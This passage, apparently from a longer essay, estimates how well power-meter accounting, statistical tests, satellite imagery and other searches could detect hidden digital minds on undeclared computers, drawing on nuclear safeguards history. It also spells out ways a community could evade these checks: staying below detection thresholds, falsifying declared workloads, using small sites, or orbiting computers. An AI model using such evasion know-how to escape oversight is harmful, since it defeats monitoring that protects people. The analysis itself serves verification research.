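The smallest loss that the accounts can reliably detect is therefore 3.29 standard deviations. At the example site, where one standard deviation is 41 kW, this is 135 kW, the extra power that 150 accelerators would use.

The multiple depends on the error rates chosen. An expert group that advises the IAEA recommended a 90–95% chance of detection with a false alarm rate below 5% (Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman, *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?*, 2014). The IAEA says it generally sets a low false alarm rate, such as 1%.

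| False alarms | Missed detections | Multiple of σ | Smallest reliably detected use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 2.93 | 133 accelerators |
| 5% | 5% | 3.29 | 150 accelerators |
| 1% | 5% | 3.97 | 181 accelerators |
| 1% | 1% | 4.65 | 212 accelerators |

If accounts are balanced monthly with a 5% false-alarm rate, an honest community would face a false alarm about every 20 months, and an inspectorate overseeing 100 honest communities would have about five to investigate each month. Kuperman and colleagues warn that operators who get too many false alarms may ignore them or switch off the detection system. In *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, Lyman (2005) argued for accepting more false alarms, as airline passengers do at security checks, because missing a single bomb would be so disastrous.

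An alarm also doesn't mean the community is probably guilty. Suppose one community in 100 is hiding 150 accelerators' worth of work. In a typical month, the inspectorate gets about one alarm from that community and five from honest ones, so only about 16% of alarms are real.

Even if the meter reads exactly 8.2 MW for the month, inspectors can say with 95% confidence that hidden use was below 67 kW, equivalent to 75 accelerators, but they cannot rule out a smaller amount.

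### What the example site can detect

The inspectorate's working threshold is 1% of the site, or 100 accelerators. The meter's detection limit of 150 is 50% above that, though a community hiding exactly 100 would still have a 71% chance of setting off the alarm. An inspectorate determined not to miss a single mind would need a threshold of one accelerator, and the meter's limit is 150 times that. One hidden mind would raise the chance of an alarm from 5% to only 5.2%.

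These results assumed that inspectors knew exactly how much power the declared work should draw. In practice they must estimate it, and programs that keep a machine equally busy can draw different amounts of power. If the expected power is uncertain by 5%, that adds a standard deviation of 410 kW. Combining this with the meter's 41 kW gives a total of 412 kW. The smallest undeclared use that inspectors can reliably detect then rises to about 1,360 kW, or 1,500 accelerators, which is 15 times the working threshold.

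Only 2,000 accelerators were in doubt, and they would add 1,800 kW if all were busy. Once the uncertainty in expected power passes about 6.7%, the accounts can't reliably detect even that increase. With an error of 11.5%, the average for the server power model fitted to measurements, there would be a 40% chance of no alarm even if every supposedly idle machine were running hidden minds.

A better electricity meter would therefore make little difference until inspectors could predict the power of declared work more accurately. Adding a heat meter would also make little difference. If it were as accurate as the electricity meter and fully independent of it, averaging the two would cut the measurement error from 41 kW to 29 kW, but the 410 kW would remain.

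A community that knows these figures can stay within them. The IAEA calls the nuclear version "diversion into MUF", in which the operator removes material and lets the loss appear in the balance, hoping inspectors will blame measurement error. If the community ran hidden work on 40 accelerators, the 36 kW excess would set off the 5% alarm only 22% of the time, even if inspectors knew the expected power exactly.

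In another method on the agency's list, the operator removes material but leaves the old entry in the records. The books then balance, and inspectors can find the loss only by measuring the container. A community could similarly claim that 100 machines ran a declared workload when they ran something else. The remainder would be zero, so inspectors also have to check that the declared work took place.

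### Errors that average out and errors that do not

Averaging many readings reduces random errors but not systematic ones. Random errors make some readings too high and others too low, so they partly cancel, and the standard deviation of the average falls with the square root of the number of readings. A systematic error is the same in every reading. If a badly calibrated meter reads 0.5% low, the average of a thousand readings will also be 0.5% low.

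Most instruments have both random and systematic error. The table shows how the smallest use that inspectors can reliably detect changes with the length of the record, for three ways of dividing the meter's 0.5% error between the two. The middle column combines a random error of 0.4% with a systematic error of 0.3%, which add in quadrature to 0.5%. All three columns assume that inspectors know the expected power.

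| Length of record | All random | Mixed | All systematic |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 150 accelerators | 150 | 150 |
| One year | 43 | 96 | 150 |
| Ten years | 14 | 91 | 150 |

In the mixed case, nine more years of records lower the smallest detectable use by only five accelerators. Even where longer records improve the average, hidden minds are running while inspectors wait. In the all-random column, the smallest detectable use falls from 150 accelerators over a month to 43 over a year, but 43 accelerators running for a year supply 43 mind-years, compared with about 12 for 150 accelerators running for a month.

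Dividing the hall into smaller balance areas has a similar effect. Suppose each of the 51 electrical panels has its own meter with an independent error of 0.5%. When inspectors add up the readings, errors in opposite directions partly cancel, and the standard deviation of the total is 5.7 kW instead of 41 kW. But if a technician calibrated all 51 meters against the same faulty instrument, they would all be wrong in the same direction, and the total would be as uncertain as before. The 5% error in expected power may also be shared across panels, because inspectors who underestimate how much power a declared program needs will underestimate it on every panel where that program runs.

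Testing each panel separately helps only if the hidden work is concentrated. A panel that normally carries 161 kW has a standard deviation of 0.8 kW, so a test would reliably detect three hidden accelerators on one panel. But 51 separate tests at a 5% false alarm rate would produce two or three false alarms in an ordinary month.

### Adding up daily balances

Inspectors can also balance the accounts more often and watch for small excesses that keep recurring. The IAEA calls frequent balancing near-real-time accountancy. It also tracks the running total of material unaccounted for (MUF) over several periods.

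A simple running total has a weakness, since random errors make it wander even when nothing is missing. In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page proposed a test that allows for this:

S_today = max(0, S_yesterday + x − k)

Here x is today's excess and k is an allowance that inspectors subtract each day. The total, S, never falls below zero, so a long run of low readings can't offset a later theft. Inspectors raise an alarm when S passes a chosen level.

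Suppose the daily excess varies randomly with a standard deviation of 100 kW because the declared programs are busier on some days than others. A single day's test could reliably detect only an excess of at least 329 kW, the power drawn by 366 accelerators. If the community then starts using 100 accelerators, the excess grows by 90 kW. With 45 kW subtracted each day as an allowance, the running total rises by about 45 kW a day and passes an alarm level of 500 kW in about 11 days. An honest community would trigger a false alarm roughly once in 20 months, no more often than with the monthly test.

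Page's test works only if the average error is close to zero. If inspectors had underestimated the expected power by 90 kW, the total would climb in the same way even with no hidden work. They could correct for this by treating the usual excess as normal, but they would then miss any hidden minds that had been running since the first day.

### Why large plutonium plants are hard to account for

Nuclear inspectors have worked with these limits for decades. The IAEA based its expected errors for closing a balance on operating experience from the 1970s. Applying the 3.29 rule to those errors gives the largest amount of material for which inspectors could use accounts to reliably detect the loss of one significant quantity (8 kg of plutonium, or 75 kg of uranium-235 in low-enriched uranium).

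| Type of plant or store | Expected error | Largest amount per balance |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium enrichment | 0.2% | 11,400 kg of uranium-235 |
| Uranium fuel fabrication | 0.3% | 7,600 kg of uranium-235 |
| Plutonium fuel fabrication | 0.5% | 490 kg of plutonium |
| Plutonium reprocessing | 1% | 240 kg of plutonium |
| Separate scrap store | 4% | 61 kg of plutonium |
| Separate waste store | 25% | 10 kg of plutonium |

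In 1990, Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology pointed out that large reprocessing plants, which dissolve used reactor fuel and separate out the plutonium, far exceed such limits. Lyman recounts Miller's calculation for a plant that handles 800 tonnes of fuel a year. With a 1% error and one balance a year, the smallest loss the plant could reliably detect was 246 kg of plutonium, more than 30 significant quantities. To detect a loss of 8 kg, it would have had to cut its error to about 0.03%.

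The IAEA had used the 3.29 formula to set an "accountancy verification goal", a target based on what its instruments could achieve. Kuperman and colleagues object that this lowered the standard to fit the available measurements. The agency dropped the goal from its 1991 criteria. Some saw this as an attempt to strengthen the standard, but Lyman suggests it could also have been a way to conceal how poor the accounts were.

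Miller thought weekly balances could solve part of the problem, since much less plutonium passes through a plant in a week than in a year. But cleaning out the equipment, measuring everything and resolving the discrepancies takes about a week, so a plant that did this weekly would have no time left to operate. Operators instead have to estimate what is inside the pipes and tanks while the plant is running. A data centre has an advantage because inspectors can read its electricity meters every minute without stopping any work.

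Better instruments have not removed the underlying limit. The IAEA's expected error for plutonium reprocessing was 1% when Miller wrote and still 1% in the agency's 2022 glossary.

### The shortfalls at Tokai

Three cases at Tokai, in Japan, show how long a gap can last even when the government cooperates. The first was at a plutonium fuel plant that opened in 1988. Its operators soon noticed powder sticking inside the gloveboxes, the sealed enclosures in which staff handle plutonium. They measured this powder from outside the gloveboxes, with an overall uncertainty of about 15%. By 1994 the MUF had reached 69 kg. Fifteen per cent of that is more than 10 kg, so inspectors could not rule out the loss of a significant quantity even if nearly all the missing plutonium was in the gloveboxes.

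The IAEA wanted the operator to cut the gloveboxes open, but the operator refused. Kuperman and colleagues report that the operator agreed only after an American advocacy group, the Nuclear Control Institute, made the discrepancy public. The operator spent $100 million removing and replacing equipment, and in November 1996 announced that the discrepancy was below 10 kg.

In the second case, the site had accumulated scrap containing 100 to 150 kg of plutonium. Much of it was too impure for the available instruments to measure accurately, and errors on the worst material ranged from 10% to 50%. With a 10% error, the smallest loss that inspectors could reliably detect from 150 kg was 49 kg, about six significant quantities.

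The third and largest gap was at Tokai's reprocessing plant. In January 2003 Japan said that the plant had recovered 206 kg less plutonium than expected since 1977. It had extracted 6.9 tonnes from 1,003 tonnes of fuel, according to The Japan Times' *Tokai plutonium removal figures revised* (2003). The government later blamed a calculation error and denied that anyone had taken plutonium out. By its new figures, 106 kg was in liquid waste, 12 kg was in the cut-up metal tubes that had held the fuel, and 29 kg had decayed into another element, which left 59 kg unaccounted for.

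Lyman doubted that anyone could know those amounts so precisely, because both kinds of waste are hard to measure and the original estimate of plutonium in the fuel was uncertain. The IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, said the agency remained confident that nobody had diverted any material, according to UN News' *Nuclear material in Japan incorrectly measured in past, IAEA confirms*. The agency had been working with Japan on better measurements, and in 1996 had agreed to sample the liquid waste.

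Both positions can be reasonable. Nobody has produced evidence of theft, and a systematic error of 1% in about 7.1 tonnes would be 71 kg, so a gap of 59 kg after 26 years would be unremarkable by the IAEA's own expected error. But 59 kg is still more than seven significant quantities.

Operators sometimes find more missing plutonium than they expected. When a French fuel plant at Cadarache closed, its operator estimated that about 8 kg remained in the gloveboxes. Kuperman and colleagues report that two weeks into the 2009 clean-up, workers had collected 22 kg, and officials thought the total might reach 39 kg. A community's unexplained power could also have an innocent cause that nobody estimated correctly, so an inspectorate shouldn't assume that one explanation accounts for the whole gap.

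### The leak at THORP

In 2005 the accounts at a British plant revealed a real loss, but months late. The Thermal Oxide Reprocessing Plant (THORP) at Sellafield had a broken pipe that was leaking dissolved nuclear fuel into a sealed room. By the time the company discovered the leak on 20 April, it had lasted at least eight months and released 83,000 litres, according to Engineering X's *Towards a simpler and safer nuclear sector*. The liquid contained 22 tonnes of uranium and 160 kg of plutonium, which is 20 significant quantities. (Lyman gives 19 tonnes and 190 kg.)

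World Nuclear News' *Thorp report calls for sustained excellence* describes a leak that worsened in January, when the pipe broke completely. Several safety detectors were not working properly, and the first indication came in March, when the company's accountants noticed that the amounts sent and received did not match. A camera inspection in April confirmed the leak. The accounts served as an independent check, revealing a problem that the instruments designed to find leaks had missed.

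They were still far too slow for their main purpose. The European inspectors responsible for THORP aimed to detect the loss of one significant quantity within a month. The inspectors had access to the company's records and ran their own statistical tests, but Lyman found no indication that they noticed the leak any sooner. In 2001 the company and the inspectors had described near-real-time accountancy at the plant as "fully operational". After the leak, the company said that its accounting system was not designed to track material so quickly.

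Some of the evidence had been available earlier. The US Department of Energy's *Significant Radioactive Leak at Sellafield due to Operational Complacency* (2005) reports that operators made the leak worse by failing to monitor the plant's instruments. An inspectorate could have the same problem if it collected power readings every second but looked at them only once a year. THORP was an easier test than a deliberate diversion would be, because nobody was adjusting the records to hide the loss.

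### Rokkasho and the case for other measures

An international effort began developing the inspection system for Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant in the 1990s, while the plant was being designed and built, which gave it a chance to design better accounts from the start. The plant is meant to process 800 tonnes of fuel a year, containing about 8,000 kg of plutonium. Shirley Johnson, who had led the IAEA's work on the system, wrote in 2009 that a 1% error would amount to 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. She had acknowledged in 2006 that even with an error of 0.7–0.8%, the system could not come close to the goal of detecting a loss of one significant quantity. At 0.7%, the smallest loss it could reliably detect would be 184 kg.

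Instruments that monitor the liquids inside the plant did not solve this. Kuperman and colleagues cite a total error of 6% for one of them. They also criticise the decision to have the IAEA share a laboratory with the operator, which saved money but made tampering easier. The system's designers thought its success depended most on full cooperation between the agency, the government and the operator, which inspectors can't count on when they suspect cheating.

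The IAEA answers that accounts are one of several measures. Johnson wrote that the agency needs additional measures at Rokkasho for this reason, including random inspections at short notice. Reprocessing plants also use seals on tanks of plutonium solution and cameras over the ponds where used fuel arrives. The Japanese government gave its critics a similar reply, according to *Japan's Separated Plutonium Inventory (as at 2004)* by CNIC, a Japanese citizens' group that follows nuclear policy.

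The reply is fair, because a thief has to defeat the seals, cameras and inspectors as well as the accounts. But those other measures have gaps too. Kuperman and colleagues note that a reprocessing plant has too many pipes, valves and pumps for cameras and seals to cover. In a document on planning inspections country by country, the IAEA (2014) wrote that accounts would "remain at the core" of its system.

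A camera at the exit of a reprocessing plant can make up for a poor plutonium balance, because plutonium has to leave the plant before anyone can make a bomb from it. This argument is weaker for computation, because hidden minds can run on the declared machines without ever leaving them. A server hall is easier to watch than a reprocessing plant, and seals and cameras would provide good evidence that no machine had moved, but they would not show what the machines were running.

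### Larger communities, larger errors

In accounts of both nuclear material and computing, measurement error is usually a percentage, so it grows with the total, while the amount that matters, such as the plutonium needed for a bomb, stays the same. The Tokai reprocessing plant separated 259 kg of plutonium in 2004, according to CNIC. With a 1% error, the smallest loss that can be reliably detected from that amount is 8.5 kg, close to one significant quantity. The tests then planned at Rokkasho were to separate about 3.5 tonnes, and the same error raises that figure to 115 kg, or 14 significant quantities.

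The next table applies the rule to communities of different sizes. In each, declared work accounts for 80% of the accelerators, and the rest are reported as idle.

| Accelerators declared | Smallest reliably detected use, meter error of 0.5% only | With 5% uncertainty in expected power as well |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.5 | 15 |
| 1,000 | 15 | 150 |
| 10,000 | 150 | 1,500 |
| 1,000,000 | 15,000 | 150,000 |

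If meter error were the only uncertainty, the accounts could meet a fixed threshold of 100 accelerators at sites with up to about 6,700 accelerators. Adding the 5% uncertainty lowers that limit to about 660. If a mind needs only 10^13 operations per second, each accelerator in the table could run 100 minds, and the largest community could run 1.5 million hidden minds without being reliably detected, even with meter error alone.

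Baker and colleagues chose a definition of large-scale computing that follows the growth of leading AI projects, so the amount of computing that concerns them rises as data centres get bigger. Small uses that hide within the sensors' margins of error therefore matter less for the AI agreements they have in mind than for a welfare standard, which has no reason to tolerate more hidden minds when a community buys more machines.

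When errors are independent, the total error grows more slowly than the number of halls. If a community had 100 halls like the example, each with its own meter and its own random errors, the total error would be 10 times that of one hall, not 100 times. The smallest reliably detected use would be 1,500 accelerators out of a million instead of 15,000. This threshold would still rise as the community grew, and any error common to all the halls would grow in proportion to their number.

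The accounts can meet a threshold of one accelerator only at very small sites. With a 0.5% meter and perfect knowledge of the expected power, they could meet it at a site of up to about 67 accelerators. Adding the 5% uncertainty in expected power lowers that limit to about six.

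## Searching for computers outside the declared sites

According to Hansard (1990), the record of the British Parliament, the IAEA announced on 27 November 1990 that its inspectors could account for all the nuclear material under inspection in Iraq. Within a year, after the Gulf War, inspectors with much wider powers had uncovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium and design a bomb. The IAEA's announcement, which nobody has shown to be wrong, covered only the material that Iraq had declared.

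Iraq did some of its secret work at the Tuwaitha research centre, which the IAEA visited twice a year. The declared reactors, laboratory and store took up little more than a quarter of the site. Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues (2010), in *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional*, list the work Iraqi scientists did in other buildings there, including separating plutonium and testing enrichment machines. Iraq had also built or begun larger plants elsewhere in the country.

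At one of these, Tarmiya, the electricity supply was an important clue. Iraq said it made transformers there. Thorne (1992), in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq*, recounts that the first team to visit, in May 1991, noticed a huge electrical load and many identical distribution cabinets, which did not fit that explanation. Veterans of the American bomb programme of the 1940s then studied the team's photographs. Iraq had been using electromagnetic enrichment, an old method that uses large magnets and a lot of electricity to separate the two main kinds of uranium.

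The team learned of Tarmiya from a tip, not by searching for heavy users of electricity. At least one government had suspected the site before the war, and the inspectors arrived with instructions to look for enrichment, though by a different method from the one used there. Rosenthal and colleagues doubt that the same tip would have helped a year earlier, because the IAEA would have needed much stronger evidence to demand entry.

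In July 1991 Iraq admitted to having nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium that, according to Thorne, it had never reported. Rosenthal and colleagues, however, write that Iraq had properly declared its large imports from Niger and Portugal. They add that it had also produced more than 100 tons of uranium concentrate from its own ore, and that this concentrate was not yet pure enough for the normal inspection rules to apply. On their account, the gap in reporting was due partly to the rules and partly to Iraq's dishonesty.

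### The Additional Protocol

Before 1991, IAEA inspectors on routine visits could go only to agreed points inside declared plants. The agency could request a special inspection elsewhere, but governments had come to regard such a request as an accusation. North Korea refused one in 1993.

The Model Additional Protocol of 1997 made wider access for inspectors more routine. A government that accepts it must describe all its nuclear fuel work, including mines, relevant research and the manufacture of certain equipment. It must also let inspectors into any building on a declared nuclear site. According to the Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements*, the IAEA must give at least 24 hours' notice to visit any other location it specifies, but can give as little as two hours for some inspections at declared plants.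 By 30 June 2025, 144 countries had protocols in force, according to the IAEA.

The protocol also extended environmental sampling to places that governments had not declared. Inspectors wipe surfaces with a cloth, and a laboratory measures the composition of single particles of uranium or plutonium. In 1992 North Korea said it had separated less than 100 grams of plutonium, all in one campaign, but samples from its plant pointed to several. The method works because handling nuclear material leaves particles behind, and a computer leaves no comparable trace in the room where it ran.

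Inspectors still need to know where to take the samples. Baker describes how the IAEA combines its own information with tips from national intelligence agencies, then investigates suspect sites. He found that the older inspection system repeatedly missed undeclared sites, while the system with the Additional Protocol had no known major failures as of 2023. That record is encouraging, but it covers only a few known attempts to cheat and would not include a site that nobody has found.

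Communities that run digital minds could accept similar duties. They might declare every building whose electricity supply exceeds a set limit, along with any firm that makes server cooling equipment, and let inspectors visit other places at a day's notice. In that day, a mind running 1,000 times faster than a brain would live through 2.7 years, so even this notice is long. Delay can also give people time to remove evidence. In June 1991 Iraqi officials stopped a team of inspectors at the gate of a military camp, and two of them climbed a water tower and saw a convoy driving away. Their colleagues chased it and photographed nearly a hundred heavy vehicles carrying enrichment equipment.

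### Signs of a computing site

Computing leaves no particles for inspectors to sample, so they have to look for the things a computing site needs, which are a building, cooling, electricity and equipment. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes three features that together distinguish a modern AI data centre from a warehouse or factory in satellite images. Cooling units with fans on top stand beside the building or on its roof. Backup generators sit in rows along its sides. A substation, where high-voltage power lines connect to the site, is usually nearby. During construction, images can also show cleared land and foundations, and sometimes where the rows of server racks will go.

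Thermal images can show whether equipment exists and whether it is working. In December 2025, the British company SatVu (2025) released a thermal image, at 3.5-metre resolution, of a large bitcoin-mining site at Rockdale, Texas. The company said the image showed which rooftop chillers and transformers were active and which were dormant. Space.com's *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* notes that SatVu did not name the facility, but that Rockdale has a mine that uses 700 MW. The satellite probably took the picture in 2023, before it failed that December.

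The image is good evidence that heat can reveal activity, but weak evidence that it can reveal an unknown site. SatVu knew where to point the camera, and 700 MW is 7,000 times the 100 kW that 100 accelerators, the inspectorate's working threshold, would draw. SatVu's next satellite, with similar resolution, reached orbit in March 2026.

An electricity company may notice a computing site by its pattern of use. Most commercial buildings use much more power by day than by night, while a data centre's demand is high and steady. Refrigerated warehouses, telephone exchanges and many factories also have high, steady demand, so this pattern is only a reason to investigate further.

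Purchases leave records too. Iraq's secret programme depended on imported power supplies and centrifuge parts, and exporters at the time had no duty to tell the IAEA about them. The Additional Protocol now requires governments to report exports of certain specialised equipment, though the agency does not systematically verify the reports. For computing, chip purchase records are the most useful, but Baker and colleagues suggest also checking the suppliers of other data-centre components. A large order for chillers or transformers might lead inspectors to a site whose chips never appeared in the register, although hospitals and factories also buy both.

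### How small a site can searchers find?

All these signs weaken as the site gets smaller. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares sites of different sizes, measured by the number of H100s that would match their computing power. H100s are much like the example's accelerators.

| Accelerators | Power | Usual cooling equipment | Data centres worldwide above this power |
|---|---|---|---|
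| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 335–1,325 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, as on hospitals and hotels | Between 1,325 and 30,000 |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Packaged air conditioners, as on 43% of US commercial buildings | 10,000–30,000 |

The cooling equipment of a 10 MW site stands out because the site needs a building of only about 2,000 square metres. Cooling towers are rare on American commercial buildings except those more than nine times that size. At 1 MW, the cooling equipment is unremarkable.

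An experiment by Joshua Clymer supports this cut-off. His program for recognising data centres in satellite images identified every one in his sample above 10 MW and missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW. Four misses are too few to locate the limit precisely, and Koopmanschap and Barten caution that more effort, or an intelligence agency's methods, might find smaller sites.

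Even a much better program would flag too many buildings at the inspectorate's threshold, because so many ordinary buildings use 100 kW. Suppose a territory has a million commercial buildings, one of which contains 100 undeclared accelerators. A program that always recognised that building, and wrongly flagged only 1% of the rest, would produce about 10,000 false leads. At ten visits a day, inspectors would need almost three years to check them all.

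### What public searches have achieved

Epoch AI runs a public survey of large AI data centres. In November 2025 it covered 13 sites, all in the United States. These had about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents that chip companies had delivered worldwide, a share that *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (Epoch AI, 2025) puts at about 15%. By 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the survey covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% range from 30% to 79%.

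The researchers usually start with a written clue, such as a news report, company announcement or building permit, and then look for the site in images. For example, after reading that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched images of the county, found a large area of newly cleared land, and recognised the buildings as similar to those at an Amazon site in Indiana. They have also found sites by accident, such as when they came across Amazon and Microsoft data centres while looking for part of a Meta data centre in Ohio.

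To estimate a site's power, they count its cooling units, work out each unit's capacity from features such as the number and size of its fans, and calculate

computing power = capacity per unit × number of units / cooling overhead

Epoch AI estimates a data center's power capacity from its cooling equipment, allowing for heat from lighting and power supplies. At a Google building in Omaha, it counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and estimated a capacity of 210.5 MW, which almost exactly matches a permit document. Most results are less precise. Epoch AI expects 80% of its power estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so a site measured at 10 MW could easily be using 7 MW or 14 MW. Mistaking one kind of cooling for another can cause a much larger error. Epoch AI once calculated 1.5 GW for a Microsoft site, which was unrealistic for a building of its size, because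 it had taken the site's air-cooled condensers for cooling towers.

The remaining 54% of capacity is not necessarily secret, because Epoch AI prioritises the largest sites and mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024. But its researchers acknowledge that many data centres below 100 MW could add up to a significant amount of computing. The example community's entire declared site is a tenth of that size.

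Counting chips by owner covers more of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to the companies that owned them. Searchers could probably trace many of the others, leaving around a million with no known owner. That number limits the size of a secret AI project, but the 100 accelerators that matter to the inspectorate are only 0.01% of it.

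The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* tested how well images alone can check companies' claims. One case was a 100 MW data centre at Ajman in the United Arab Emirates, whose builder announced on 21 April 2025 that the steel structures were complete. An image from 3 April showed unfinished foundations, and the steelwork still looked incomplete in August.

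The other case was xAI's Colossus site in Memphis, Tennessee. In April 2025, photographs from an aeroplane showed 35 gas turbines there, although the company had been offered permits for 15. xAI began dismantling the extra ones after public complaints, and an October satellite image showed 12.

Both cases involved known sites, and the study concludes that such images are poorly suited to finding unknown data centres. A finished building changes little in appearance, and even a very large data centre may look like any other industrial hall. Searching this way would also be expensive, since commercial images start at about $15 per square kilometre. Covering 10,000 square kilometres once would cost at least $150,000, and many times more at higher resolution. An inspectorate would get more from images of places it already had some reason to suspect.

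### Why the search gets harder each year

Scher and Thiergart doubt that searchers can reliably find secret data centres, partly because sites of around 10 MW are so common. They also note that chips' computing power per watt has been growing about 1.6-fold a year, so the same work needs a smaller building and less electricity each year.

At that rate, efficiency rises about tenfold in five years. Today, a search that can find any site above 10 MW would miss at most 10,000 of the example's accelerators in one place. In five years it could miss the equivalent of 105,000, and a few machines drawing under 10 kW could match the 100 accelerators at the inspectorate's threshold. Efficiency may improve more slowly. If it doubles only every 2.7 years, the rate used earlier to project the future of ordinary chips, it would rise by a factor of 3.6 in five years, and the search could still miss more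 computing power than it can today.

The largest AI projects are still easy to see because their developers have so far used efficiency gains to build bigger sites. But running a mind does not take more computation as chips improve, so the site needed to run one can become smaller and harder to find.

### What happened when governments banned mining

The nearest thing to a real test of such a search is the attempt by several governments to find and close cryptocurrency mines. Miners run specialised machines around the clock, guessing answers to an arithmetic puzzle in return for digital coins. Like hidden AI systems, the machines work in groups of any size and need plenty of electricity but little communication.

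China banned bitcoin mining in 2021. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimates each country's share of the world's bitcoin mining from the locations that groups of miners report. China's share fell from 44% in May 2021 to zero in July and August, then jumped to 22% in September. Miners could hardly have rebuilt an industry of that size within a month, so much of it had probably kept running while the published figure was zero.

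The September figure corresponds to about 30 × 10^18 guesses a second. If the machines used 50 to 70 joules per trillion guesses, which was typical at the time, they drew between 1.5 and 2.1 GW, at least 15,000 times the inspectorate's threshold. In November 2025 Reuters reported an estimate by Hashrate Index, an industry data service, that China still had about 14% of the world's bitcoin mining.

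These numbers don't show that the Chinese authorities were unable to find the mines. Some local officials may have known about them and not wanted to close them, since mines can use up surplus electricity. The ban tested officials' willingness to enforce it as well as their ability to find mines, and a community's own police might be just as reluctant to look for hidden minds.

Malaysia's national electricity company, Tenaga Nasional, had a stronger motive, because miners were stealing its power. The country's energy ministry said in November 2025 that the company had found 13,827 premises mining illegally since 2020, at a cost of about 4.6 billion ringgit ($1.1 billion), or roughly 330,000 ringgit each. At half a ringgit per kilowatt-hour, 330,000 ringgit would buy about 660,000 kWh, or a steady 75 kW for a year. The average mine may therefore have been close to the inspectorate's threshold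 and far smaller than anything satellite searches have found.

The company's main advantage was that theft leaves a gap in its accounts. It put meters at local substations so it can compare the electricity supplied to a neighbourhood with the amount its customers' meters record. This is a material balance for a street instead of a plant, and inspectors can use it to work out roughly where to look. However, the method detects unpaid electricity, not computing. Nobody knows how many mines the company missed, so a detection rate can't be calculated from its 13,827 discoveries.

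An inspectorate could copy the approach by requiring electricity companies to report unexplained losses and unusual steady loads. Researchers can calculate the world's total bitcoin mining power from the difficulty of the bitcoin puzzle and the rate at which miners solve it, so they know how much there is to find. Nobody has a comparable figure for the number of minds, so an inspectorate would not know how many it had yet to find.

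### Computers in space

A community with its own spacecraft could run computers off the Earth, beyond the reach of electricity companies and surprise visits. It would still have to get rid of the heat. In a vacuum there is no air or water to carry it away, so the spacecraft must radiate it. An ideal surface at absolute temperature T radiates

σT⁴

watts per square metre, where σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, 5.67 × 10^-8. At 300 K this comes to 459 watts. A 1 MW computer therefore needs about 2,200 square metres of radiating surface, and the example site at full load would need 21,800, or about three football pitches. A flat panel that radiates from both sides can be half as large. Real surfaces need more area, because they radiate less than an ideal one and absorb some sunlight.

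Hotter radiators can be much smaller. At 350 K the same surface gives off 851 watts per square metre, so radiating 1 MW takes only about 1,200 square metres, provided the chips can tolerate the temperature.

Searchers would look for the infrared light from these surfaces. If the community put its whole 10 MW site in orbit around the Sun at the Earth's distance, the site would give off about as much heat as a dark asteroid 97 metres across. NASA estimated in 2025 that astronomers had found fewer than half of the near-Earth asteroids larger than 140 metres, so a search could easily miss the site. A telescope that detected it would show only a faint moving point, and astronomers would need further observations to tell whether it was an asteroid.

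A spacecraft running a single mind on one accelerator would need 2.2 square metres of radiator, about the size of a door. NASA's WISE telescope, which surveyed the whole sky in 2010, could detect sources as faint as about one thousandth of a jansky (a unit astronomers use to measure brightness) at a wavelength of 12 micrometres. In principle, it could have detected this radiator from about 480,000 km away, a little beyond the Moon. In practice the distance would be shorter, because WISE reached that sensitivity by combining several exposures, and the spacecraft would move between them. For the foreseeable future, inspectors would learn more by checking what each rocket carries before launch.

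### Radiators for computers at the Landauer limit

A computer that reached the Landauer limit, the least heat that erasing a bit can release, would need far less radiator. The heat per erasure is kT ln 2, and each square metre radiates σT⁴. Dividing one by the other gives the area needed for one erasure per second:

area = k ln 2 / (σT³)

A colder computer releases less heat per erasure, in proportion to its absolute temperature T, but the power its radiator emits per unit area falls much faster, in proportion to T⁴. The radiator area needed therefore scales as T⁻³, so cooling the computer to a tenth of its temperature cuts the heat tenfold but requires a thousand times the area. The table assumes that a mind needs 10^15 operations per second and that each operation erases 1,000 bits.

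| Temperature | Heat from one mind | Radiating area | Wavelength at which it is brightest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 K | 2.9 milliwatts | 6 square millimetres | 0.01 mm |
| 30 K | 0.29 milliwatts | 62 square centimetres | 0.1 mm |
| 3 K | 0.029 milliwatts | 6 square metres | 1 mm |

The last row is too optimistic, because radiation left over from the early universe warms everything in space to about 2.7 K. A radiator at 3 K absorbs about two thirds as much as it gives off, so the mind would need around 20 square metres.

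Nobody can yet build such a computer, but the table shows that a large radiator can release little heat. At 3 K, a surface bigger than many living rooms would release about 30 millionths of a watt, at wavelengths WISE could not detect.

### Searches for heat from other stars

Astronomers have already looked for the waste heat of enormous artificial structures. In 1960 the physicist Freeman Dyson suggested that an advanced civilisation might surround its star with collectors to capture its light. The collectors would warm up and radiate the energy as infrared, whatever the civilisation had used it for. The star would look too dim in visible light and too bright in infrared.

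Richard Carrigan (2009) searched data from IRAS, an infrared satellite that flew in 1983. The satellite could detect a complete shell around a star like the Sun out to about 1,000 light-years. He found only a few weak candidates, all with possible natural explanations.

Suazo and colleagues (2024) looked for partial shells in a search called Project Hephaistos. They compared visible and infrared measurements of about five million stars with models of how each would look if collectors at 100 to 700 K blocked at least a tenth of its light. After removing stars with dust, nearby clouds or poor data, they had seven candidates, all small red stars. Ren, Garrett and Siemion (2024) then found radio sources close to three of the seven. They suggested that distant, dusty galaxies behind the stars were supplying the extra infrared light.

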